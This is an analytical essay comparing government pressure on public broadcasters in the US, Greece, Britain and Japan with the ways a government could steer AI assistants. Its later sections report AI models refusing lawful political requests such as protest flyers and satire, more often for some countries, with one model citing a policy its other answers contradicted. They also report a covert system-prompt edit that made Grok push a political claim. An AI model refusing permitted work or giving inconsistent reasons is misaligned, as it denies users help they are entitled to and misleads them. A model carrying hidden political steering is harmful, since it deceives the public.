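On 1 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and every federal agency to stop funding NPR and PBS, saying they were biased. According to Michigan Public's *Federal judge finds Trump violated free speech by ordering NPR defunded* (2026), the order said that it did not matter which viewpoints the two organisations promoted, only that neither gave a fair, accurate or unbiased account of events. The next day the National Endowment for the Arts cancelled two grants for NPR's literary and music programmes, and the Education Department ended a $78 million grant for children's programmes.

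In July 2025 Congress went further and, at Trump's request, withdrew the $1.1 billion it had approved for the CPB for the next two years. It had approved half of that money only four months earlier. The CPB dissolved itself on 28 February 2026. By July 2026, public media organisations had laid off more than 500 people, as Folkenflik (2026) reported in *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences*.

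Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding, How Will Public Media in the U.S* explains that Congress could not withdraw the money from NPR and PBS directly because most of it went to local stations. The CPB supplied 16 per cent of PBS's budget in 2025, but 37 per cent of the budget of Lakeland PBS, which produces the only local television news in its part of northern Minnesota. The cut, a penalty for alleged bias in national news, therefore did the most harm to small stations that the White House had not accused of anything.

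In September 2025, before it closed, the CPB awarded a new organisation $57.9 million to distribute radio programmes, although NPR had run the satellite system for decades and had expected the money. The CPB denied that the president's order had influenced it. But Randolph Moss, the judge in NPR's lawsuit, said at a preliminary stage that NPR had made "a very substantial showing" that the CPB wanted to show some compliance with the order. The CPB settled before trial and agreed to pay NPR more than $35 million.

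#### How strong was the evidence of bias?

In a list of examples published with the order, the White House stated that PBS's main news programme had used versions of "far-right" 162 times in six months and "far-left" 6 times. It also stated that PBS's coverage of the 2024 party conventions was 72 per cent negative for the Republicans and 88 per cent positive for the Democrats, and it criticised NPR for refusing to cover a story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. In a separate count, the conservative Media Research Center found that the PBS programme had 126 liberal or Democratic guests and 34 conservative or Republican ones over four months (NewsBusters, *Be My (Leftist) Guest*, 2023).

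In 2024, Uri Berliner, a senior editor at NPR, wrote that politics had intruded on its coverage of subjects such as Covid, and that he could find no registered Republicans in its Washington newsroom (National Review, *The Real Bias at NPR*, 2024).

The counts are hard to interpret without the same figures for other broadcasters, because one convention may deserve harsher coverage than the other. In Hungary, observers could compare M1 with private channels that covered the same campaign, but the White House offered no such comparison. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo), a 20-year-old academic study, did compare news outlets, using the think tanks they cited and those that members of Congress cited. Nearly all the outlets scored to the left of the average member, but the PBS programme was among the most centrist. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2012) criticised the study,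 and a reporter may well cite a think tank for its expertise rather than its politics.

Journalists' own politics also do not show that their coverage is biased. A study summarised in the Batten School's *Not fake news* found that American political journalists are much more liberal than the public but show no liberal bias in which stories they choose to cover. The study did not examine NPR or PBS. Overall, the evidence was enough to justify an independent review of NPR's news, but it did not show that both organisations were generally unfair, and it was not relevant to a music grant.

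#### What the courts decided

Moss ruled on 31 March 2026 that the order violated the constitution's protection of free speech. Government lawyers conceded that the order discriminated by viewpoint, but argued that the government could choose which speech to pay for. Moss accepted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that a government may fund its own messages and set relevant conditions for a grant, but held that it may not exclude two organisations from every federal programme to punish them for past reporting. He permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the order.

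The White House called the ruling "ridiculous" and predicted that it would eventually win, but the government did not appeal, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump*. The ruling did not restore the $1.1 billion, because Congress had withdrawn it by a separate law, and Moss could not order any useful remedy involving the CPB, which no longer existed. NPR and PBS can again compete for grants from other agencies. Although the court could stop Trump from punishing the two organisations, it could not make Congress fund them, so he still achieved most of what he wanted.

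### Money: the overnight closure of Greece's ERT

On 11 June 2013 the Greek government announced that it was closing ERT, the national public broadcaster. It cut the signal within hours, and about 2,700 people lost their jobs. Ministers acted under an emergency decree that let them abolish public bodies without a vote in parliament. Two of the three parties in the governing coalition opposed the closure.

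The government said it closed ERT because it was wasteful. Its spokesman, Simos Kedikoglou, said ERT cost up to seven times as much as a private channel and had a small audience. Critics had long complained about overstaffing and political appointments at ERT, so the accusation of waste had some basis. But the comparison with a private channel was unfair, because ERT ran several television channels, a network of regional radio stations and orchestras. Households paid for most of this through a charge of a little over €4 a month on their electricity bills, so closing ERT did little to relieve the state's general budget.

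The timing suggests another motive, because Greece's international lenders had required it to cut thousands of public-sector jobs and the first deadline was only weeks away. There is less evidence that the government meant to silence a critic. ERT had usually been close to whichever party governed, and in October 2012 its managers had taken two presenters off a morning show after they criticised a minister. Even so, the government could have reorganised ERT to reduce waste without taking its channels off the air.

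On 17 June, Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, suspended the shutdown of ERT's signal and told the government to provide a public broadcasting service until a replacement was ready. An interim channel started in July. ERT's former staff occupied its headquarters and broadcast online, with help from the European Broadcasting Union, until riot police removed them in November. In 2014 the Council of State upheld the closure of ERT.

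The replacement, NERIT, opened in May 2014. Its two most senior figures resigned that September after a dispute over live coverage of a speech by the opposition leader, Alexis Tsipras. They complained of government interference. Tsipras won the election of January 2015, and his government reopened ERT on 11 June, exactly two years after the closure. The new government chose ERT's new managers too, so the broadcaster was still not independent of whoever held office.

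### Direct orders: Britain's ban on voices

The British government took a more limited approach from 1988 to 1994. On 19 October 1988 the home secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered broadcasters not to carry words spoken by representatives of 11 organisations connected with the conflict in Northern Ireland, or words spoken in support of those organisations. The list included the IRA and armed loyalist groups, as well as Sinn Féin, a legal party that was closely linked to the IRA and had a member of parliament and dozens of local councillors.

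Hurd needed no new law because the BBC's licence and the Broadcasting Act 1981, which covered commercial stations, already let a minister ban any material from broadcast by written notice. Parliament had left this power almost unlimited, presumably because it assumed ministers would use it only in emergencies. The House of Commons debated and approved Hurd's order only after it had taken effect.

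He justified the ban by saying that terrorists drew support from appearing on radio and television, and that their appearances after attacks caused offence. He did not accuse broadcasters of bias. The offence was real, but the evidence that interviews built support was weak. Sinn Féin won 11.8 per cent of the vote in Northern Ireland's local elections in 1985, 11.2 per cent in 1989, shortly after the ban began, and 12.4 per cent in 1993. Many things affect an election, but these figures show no obvious effect from the ban.

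#### Actors' voices

The Home Office soon confirmed that the ban covered a person's voice but not reports of their words. Broadcasters could therefore show Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, speaking, as long as viewers didn't hear him. At first they used subtitles or a reporter's summary. Later they hired actors, including Stephen Rea, who matched Adams's lip movements so closely that viewers could forget they were hearing someone else. The order did not apply during election campaigns or to proceedings in Parliament, so viewers could sometimes hear the same politicians' real voices.

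The ban reduced Sinn Féin's coverage, even though dubbing made it look absurd. The Glasgow University Media Group found that appearances by Sinn Féin representatives on British network television news fell 63 per cent, from 93 in the year before the ban to 34 in the year after. An editor short of time could easily drop an interview that needed an actor and a lawyer. Some broadcasters also went beyond what the order clearly required. The commercial regulator stopped stations from playing a song by the Pogues about six men who said they had been wrongly convicted of the Birmingham pub bombings. An appeal court quashed the men's convictions in 1991.

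#### The court cases

The BBC and the commercial companies protested but did not sue. A group of journalists took the case to court and lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in February 1991. The judges held that the law gave Hurd wide discretion and that he had not used it irrationally, and they noted how little the order prevented. They did not require Hurd to show that the ban was necessary, because the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression, was not yet part of British law. The European Commission of Human Rights also rejected the journalists' complaint, in 1994.

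The government lifted the ban on 16 September 1994, about two weeks after the IRA declared a ceasefire, but kept the power to impose one. The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require Ofcom to direct its licence holders not to broadcast specified material, and the BBC's agreement with the government contains a similar clause. A court would now examine such an order more strictly, because the Human Rights Act 1998 brought the European Convention on Human Rights into British law.

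Unlike quieter forms of pressure, the ban had the merit of being public. Broadcasters could tell viewers why they were hearing an actor, so journalists could challenge the ban in court and researchers could measure its effects.

### Dismantling a firewall: Voice of America

The United States owns and funds Voice of America (VOA), which broadcasts to other countries on its behalf. Federal law requires VOA's news to be accurate and objective and protects its journalists from political interference, an arrangement known as the firewall. The chief executive of VOA's parent body, the US Agency for Global Media, can appoint or dismiss VOA's director. According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a separate International Broadcasting Advisory Board must approve either decision.

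Congress added that requirement in 2020, when Trump's appointee at the agency was seeking more ideological control over its networks. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed the whole board, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. On 14 March he ordered the agency to cut its work to the legal minimum. The agency then put more than 1,000 VOA employees on leave and tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, although there was no board to approve his removal.

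The White House said the cuts would stop taxpayers from paying for "radical propaganda". Its examples included guidance that VOA's journalists should not call members of Hamas terrorists except when quoting someone. Many Americans disliked that rule, but the BBC has a similar one, which applies to any group that commits similar attacks. A few examples are also poor evidence about a service that broadcast in 49 languages. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026) points out that officials justified dismantling the networks by objecting to content that the law protects from political interference.

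#### Winning in court while losing the service

Abramowitz and VOA's staff won several rulings. In August 2025 a district judge held that the agency could not dismiss Abramowitz without the board's approval. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the government's only argument on the main issue was that this rule interfered with the president's power to remove officials. In March 2026 a judge found that Kari Lake's tenure running the agency was invalid and that her actions had no legal force, according to Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026).

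But appeals judges twice suspended orders to bring staff back while the cases continued. During the first suspension, in 2025, the government dismissed about 600 VOA workers, according to Lawfare. The second came on 1 April 2026, according to *Trump move to bar funding for NPR, PBS stopped by court* (Majumdar, 2026). A broadcaster loses its audience, correspondents and local partners during such delays, and a later judgment can't easily bring them back.

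On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling on Abramowitz, blocking his firing as VOA director. *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director* (Keys, 2026) reported that he was still on leave. According to a declaration filed in a related case, VOA was then broadcasting in eight languages to no more than a dozen countries, compared with about 100 countries before March 2025. VOA's staff accused the government of not complying with an earlier court order on the shutdown.

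The firewall stopped an official from dismissing the director, as it was designed to, but it did not guarantee that the director would have a newsroom to run. The court found the rule constitutional partly because the president can still influence the decision by removing members of the board. This is also a weakness, because a president who can win the Senate's approval for new members can still get a director removed. While the board is empty, the director cannot be lawfully dismissed or replaced.

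### Threats: Japan's fairness warning

Japan's Broadcasting Act requires programmes to be politically fair and to present disputed issues from as many angles as possible. Japan has no independent broadcasting regulator, so the communications ministry issues licences and interprets the rule. Many Japanese legal scholars consider the rule an ethical standard for broadcasters to apply to themselves, but the government considers it binding law.

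On 8 February 2016 the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, told a parliamentary committee that the government could order a broadcaster off the air if it repeatedly broke the fairness rule and ignored official guidance. She relied on the Radio Act, which allows a suspension of up to three months. Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, said she did not expect to use the power herself but could not rule out that a later minister would.

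Takaichi defended herself by saying she had only described existing law, and a government led by another party had indeed claimed the same power in 2010. But she had also changed how the ministry would judge fairness. It had traditionally considered all of a broadcaster's programmes together, but from 2015 she maintained that a single programme could break the rule in extreme cases, which made it much easier to find a breach.

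An opposition legislator released internal ministry documents in 2023 that help explain the change. According to the documents, an adviser to Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, pressed officials in 2014 and 2015 to revise the interpretation, and complained about a programme on the private channel TBS. The ministry confirmed that the documents were its own but could not establish whether they reported every conversation accurately. Takaichi said the passages about her were fabricated. The documents are still good evidence that the pressure began with irritation at particular critics.

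#### Was there unfairness to correct?

Takaichi did not accuse any broadcaster of breaking the rule badly enough to lose its signal. The best-known complaint concerned Shigetada Kishii, an anchor at TBS, who said on air in September 2015 that the media should keep calling for the government's security bills to be scrapped. A group of the government's supporters attacked him in full-page newspaper advertisements. His remark was a weak justification for threatening every broadcaster in the country, although it was plainly an opinion on a current dispute, and under British rules a regulator might have examined whether the programme had represented the other side.

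#### The effect on NHK and others

Three prominent presenters left their programmes in the spring of 2016: Kishii, Ichiro Furutachi of TV Asahi, and Hiroko Kuniya of NHK, the public broadcaster. The press had reported all three departures before Takaichi gave her warning, although people often cite them as a result of it. Earlier pressure could have contributed. The governing Liberal Democratic Party wrote to Tokyo's main broadcasters before the 2014 election, asking them to choose guests and street interviews fairly, and in April 2015 it questioned executives from NHK and TV Asahi about particular programmes.

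NHK's deference also came from Katsuto Momii, its president from 2014. At his first press conference, he suggested that NHK could not say "left" when the government said "right". After the Kumamoto earthquake in April 2016, he told staff to base their reports on nuclear power stations on official announcements. He gave this instruction two months after the warning, but he would probably have given it anyway.

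David Kaye, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, visited Japan that month. Journalists told him, mostly anonymously, that they felt pressure to avoid offending the government. He recommended repealing the fairness rule and creating an independent regulator. The interviews are credible evidence of self-censorship, but they can't show how much of it came from one minister's statement, or which reports never aired. The ministry has never taken a broadcaster off the air for political unfairness, so it has never had to defend such a decision in court.

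### When a minister decides what is fair

Takaichi and Trump both appealed to fairness in news. Few voters object to that standard, so a politician who demands it seems to be defending the public. But somebody has to judge what is fair, and a minister has an obvious interest in the outcome. In Japan, the ministry could both interpret the duty and threaten a broadcaster's licence. In the United States, the law called for objectivity and balance but gave the president no role in judging them. Trump made that judgment himself, without a hearing, a published test or an independent finding.

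A threat can be harder to resist than a penalty. NPR could go to court over an order that named it, and the government had to justify the order to a judge. A Japanese broadcaster had little to challenge, because Takaichi had only described what a minister might do. An editor could respond by dropping a sharp commentator or softening a headline, and people outside the newsroom might not know why.

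The US Federal Communications Commission, under its chairman, Brendan Carr, put similar pressure on a commercial network when it began an early review of the licences of all the local stations owned by ABC. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked the review, ruling that the commission had violated ABC's free-speech rights to please Trump (Folkenflik, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). ABC's owner, Disney, could afford to fight, but a rural station that depends on a grant might well give in first.

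Kaye's proposal to repeal the fairness rule would have removed Takaichi's legal basis for threatening broadcasters, but repeal alone would not protect them. Greece closed ERT citing waste, and Britain banned broadcasters from airing certain speakers' voices citing terrorism. Neither government needed to find a breach of impartiality. Repeal would also leave the public with no standard to hold a biased broadcaster to. There is a stronger case for keeping the rule but taking its enforcement away from ministers. A regulator would then have to identify the programme, explain the breach and hear the broadcaster's defence before imposing a penalty, and a court could review the decision.

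## At which points could a government steer an assistant?

To change a news bulletin, a government has to influence the people who make it, and they can resign, strike or tell a reporter what happened. No editor works on an assistant's individual answers, so a government could change those answers through a collection of documents, a line of instructions or a clause in a contract, and only a few employees might know.

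Some slants in an assistant come from deliberate control, but others arise without anyone ordering them. For example, state media can affect a model even if its developer has never dealt with that state. A rule against ministerial interference would stop only the deliberate slants.

The table lists the stages that shape an answer, in order from the training text to the screen. The last row is an output filter, separate software that many operators use to check an answer before the user sees it. The times are rough and assume that the operator cooperates.

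| Layer | What a government could change | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | What the web contains, or which texts the developer uses | Months or years | Retrain the model, or partly offset the effect by fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | The guidelines and examples for good answers | Days or weeks | Fine-tune again, or restore an earlier version |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | Minutes | Delete the instruction |
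| Retrieval | The documents the assistant can find, and their ranking | Minutes or hours | Restore the documents or the ranking |
| Output filter | The subjects that block an answer | Minutes | Take the subject off the list |

### Training text

A government that controls much of a country's press also influences what models learn about that country. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *State media control influences large language models*, which reports six studies, five of them on China. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders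 or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

The team then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its Chinese-language answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

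This experiment shows that state media can change a model, but not how much it has changed commercial models, whose training text is mostly secret. To study those models, the team asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. The team also tested models on 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English.

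Newer models behave similarly. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone can't prove that state media is the cause. The Chinese experiments make state media the most likely explanation, at least for China.

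*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. So the effect so far seems to be a by-product of propaganda written for human readers. Governments that read the research now have a reason to influence chatbots deliberately.

The closest broadcasting counterpart to government influence on training data is a national news agency, whose reports many stations repeat without being ordered to. But a newsreader can name the agency, and listeners who distrust it can discount the report. A model blends its sources and usually can't identify which one shaped a phrase. The influence can also outlast the government behind it, since the training data for a Hungarian model built today may still include web pages that repeat the state channel M1's news from the Orbán years.

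Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest in languages that have little training text and are spoken mainly in one country. Maltese fits this description. A government that commissions its own model could go further and choose the texts, for example by including every ministry press release and leaving out a hostile newspaper, supposedly for copyright reasons. Outsiders could discover this only if the developer opened the training data to inspection, as the developers of Apertus did.

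Developers can filter propaganda out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers did this with Russian state propaganda, partly by filtering Russian-language text on particular topics. They cite Russia's manipulation of the web as justification, and note that Latvia's media regulator has restricted Russian state media sites. Their reasons are good, but a government could abuse the same method by adding its domestic critics to a list of unsuitable sources. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School, suggested a milder remedy to Tang, which is to avoid treating thousands of copies of one state text as thousands of independent voices.

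### Fine-tuning and refusals

China controls this layer deliberately. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. Providers must also screen content and retrain their models to prevent illegal output. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

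Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. After a campaign in 2025, the agency reported that companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu also put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the five American models did so less than 3 per cent of the time. Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. A false answer can do more harm than a refusal, because the user has no reason to look elsewhere.

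The study compares models that differ in many ways, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Chinese training text probably contributed, since most models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the rules took effect, although its academic origins may explain its low refusal rate. Since the law requires this censorship and the regulator reports that companies carry it out, deliberate control is the best explanation for much of the gap between Chinese and American models.

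Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China and 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

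Censorship also goes beyond refusals. When the team repeated the test in Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers deflected the request, often by sending the user to official channels, compared with about 2 per cent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would record these deflections as helpful answers.

China's system resembles broadcast licensing, in which a regulator threatens companies and leaves them to censor themselves. A broadcaster that drops a report deprives its audience of something to watch, but an assistant that refuses to draft a petition or translate a complaint also limits what the user can say. The refusal is private, so nobody else knows about it unless the user tells them.

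If the model is open, another developer can remove restrictions of this kind. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. Fine-tuning by a competent operator would be much harder to detect than careless fine-tuning, which can show in a model's answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers varied between attempts on 42.5 per cent of the questions and were often misspelled.

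#### Refusals that spread across borders

American models' reluctance to help with Chinese politics fits a wider pattern. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports an experiment by the Oversight Board, an expert body that Meta created to review its content decisions. In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent English requests from Australia to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers used seven kinds of request, repeated each one five times, and collected 13,524 responses.

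When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 per cent of the time for the restrictive places and 14 per cent of the time for the others, though individual models differed greatly.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
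| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It justified some refusals by citing a policy against criticising any political leader, which its other answers contradicted.

The board could not determine the cause. Developers may have trained their models to avoid putting people in danger, and someone handing out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. The flyer request also mentioned a protest in the country, so a model might have responded as if the user were there. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places.

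General sympathy for authoritarian governments doesn't explain the results either. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were less likely to recommend protesting against the restrictive ones, often citing the danger to protesters.

Whatever the cause, a government that jails its critics may gain some protection from criticism abroad without asking any AI company for it. A democracy that rents a foreign model for its citizens could import that protection too. Immigrants from Thailand or Saudi Arabia who wanted help criticising the government they had left would be among the first to notice.

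### System prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how quickly a change to the system prompt can act. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt early that morning without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The replies had largely stopped by the next day.

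Nothing suggests that a government was involved. But the Grok case shows that one edit can reach a whole public within hours, and that a company's internal rules may not stop it. People noticed because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. They would probably have missed an instruction to begin every answer about pension reform with the government's reasons for it.

Two months later, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings attributes Grok's shift to the right mostly to fine-tuning, but an overnight change is also consistent with an edited prompt.

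A line in an assistant's system prompt is the equivalent of a memo to a broadcaster's newsroom, such as the NHK president's instruction to rely on official announcements about nuclear power stations. Journalists have to carry out a memo every day, and any of them can leak it, whereas a single employee with the right password can change a system prompt. The new line can apply only to certain questions, or only during the last week of a campaign. The operator can then delete it, and unless someone has kept a record, the only evidence will be in users' saved conversations.

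### Retrieval and output filters

Controlling a model's sources gives a government less influence over its opinions than one might expect. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity's search service. In Brookings' tests, it cited only a handful of conservative outlets, but its answers to two political quizzes still leaned left. The sources were often barely relevant to the question, so the model may have relied on its training instead.

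Retrieval matters more for facts that a model can't have learned in training. If a ministry removed an auditor's new report on a failed housing scheme from the assistant's collection, the assistant might describe the scheme using only the ministry's press releases, and every citation would still be accurate. Keeping a critic off a broadcaster's guest list has a similar effect, but viewers may eventually notice the absence if the critic is a well-known politician. A user sees only the documents the assistant found, though the report's author could detect the gap by asking the assistant about the report.

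The last point of control is a filter on the assistant's output. In manual tests of Ernie Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu, Pan and Xu found that some questions made the service suggest a new topic and erase the conversation. Users can at least notice this, as audiences could notice the actors' voices during Britain's broadcasting ban. An operator could instead replace a blocked answer with a bland one without the user ever knowing. Both the Oversight Board and Pan and Xu accessed the models through developers' interfaces, and the board switched off the optional filters. Their results may therefore understate how often users of finished products meet refusals.

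### Pressure on the supplier

A government that rents a model can try to influence all these layers through the company that supplies it.

#### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), also requires contracts to make suppliers pay to remove a model if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to correct the problem.

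The order responded partly to real mistakes, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Its two principles also resemble due impartiality. But the only ideology it names as a "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes the concepts of systemic racism and unconscious bias. Americans disagree about both, and the order gives no example of bias from the other side. A supplier could reasonably conclude that it is more likely to lose a contract for one kind of slant than for the other.

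The order lets suppliers comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. The budget office, OMB, followed in December with its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to Mondaq, which publishes legal analysis, agencies must obtain documents on a model's training and acceptable uses, and give their staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases in May. Lawfare objects that suppliers may assess their own performance and that the administration is lenient with existing contracts. These gaps make the guidance a weak protection against bias, but they also make it harder for officials to abuse.

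The order covers what agencies buy, not the assistants the public uses. It could still affect the public if a company trained one model for both markets. In 2025, Brookings looked for signs of political pressure by giving seven chatbots political quizzes, and found that the mainstream ones, apart from Grok, had not moved to the right. That is mildly reassuring, but the tests came before the guidance, and quizzes are a crude measure.

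A government can steer an assistant through its contract with the supplier, much as it can steer a broadcaster through conditions on its grant. Journalists can read a published contract clause, but they can't see the changes a supplier makes in the hope of winning the next contract.

#### Letters and warnings

Officials can also pressure a company that has no contract with them. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent OpenAI a letter threatening to investigate it over ChatGPT's ranking of presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, among other evidence. This was a fair argument for ranking Trump higher, but it did not make the ranking a factual error, because the ranking was a judgement.

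According to FIRE, no lawsuit followed, but it believes the letter put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers. FIRE gives no evidence that OpenAI revised them, and outsiders would struggle to find any. Like the Japanese minister's warning to broadcasters, the letter may have influenced decisions that were never announced. Bailey wrote openly, but a minister who sponsors an assistant could privately telephone its operator.

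Federal officials may soon have a more formal basis for such warnings. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Secret distortion would wrong users. But the commission would have to decide which distortions are ideological, and it answers to a president with strong views on the subject.

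#### Local versions

Some governments want a version of a foreign assistant that suits their country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets limits on such versions. A local version may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the assistant must tell the user what kind of information is missing from the answer and why. It must also identify anything added.

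These commitments are unusually clear, and a broadcaster's audience rarely gets such a notice. But they apply to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they would presumably protect users of Malta's subscriptions but may not cover an assistant that a ministry builds on OpenAI's model. Other limits, including a ban on using the models for mass surveillance or manipulation, cover all uses, and OpenAI enforces both sets of rules itself.

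A project in the United Arab Emirates will test how firm OpenAI's limits are. On the day OpenAI published them, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. OpenAI would fine-tune an existing model. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI plans to keep offering the global version there, with notices where the law restricts an answer. If the government version follows that line, it would be a clear case of deliberate steering, though aimed at officials rather than the general public.

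The supplier's government may have influence too. OpenAI offers customised versions of ChatGPT for other countries' citizens "in coordination with the US government", so both the US government and the buyer's government may be able to steer them.

### Steering and surveillance through identity

A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, so an opposition party can record it and complain. An assistant that knows who is asking could, for instance, fail to mention a right of appeal to the people likely to use it, and nobody would see both versions of the answer.

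Identity checks would also make steering harder to detect. An auditor can easily open test accounts on a commercial chatbot, but Ukraine's Diia.AI runs on the state's own portal for documents, and GOV.UK Chat requires a government login. To test such a service with realistic users, an auditor may need the state to issue artificial identities. The state could then recognise the test accounts and make sure they received fair answers.

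#### What the logs would show

A conventional radio or television set sends no record of what its owner listens to or watches. An assistant's log can contain each question and answer, the time and the user's account. Over a few months, one person might ask about a debt, an abortion, a relative's immigration status and how to join a strike. A search history would show the same subjects, but people tell an assistant much more about their circumstances to get better answers. If the account is linked to a tax or health record, officials could identify the person.

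Operators need to keep some records to correct mistakes, and a Korean user who loses money because of a wrong answer may need them as evidence. Anonymous counts of the topics users raise can show a ministry which benefit rules confuse people, but they could also show the governing party which criticisms of its policies are spreading, like a continuous opinion poll that the opposition can't see.

Logs also make it possible to punish people for their questions. Pan and Xu found censorship of accounts as well as single answers, and mention that repeated blocked queries may lead to suspension. Democracies have milder versions of the problem. FIRE points out that OpenAI's policy allows it to scan conversations and possibly report them to the police, so users must accept that risk or give up the service. Reporting a credible threat of violence is defensible, but when the state sponsors the assistant,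 users may reasonably wonder whether the police can get the logs without requesting them.

People may censor themselves even if no official reads their conversations. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Other events could have contributed to the drop, and reading an encyclopedia differs from talking to an assistant. Still, a person who stopped looking up terrorism might also hesitate to ask a government chatbot how to challenge a minister's decision.

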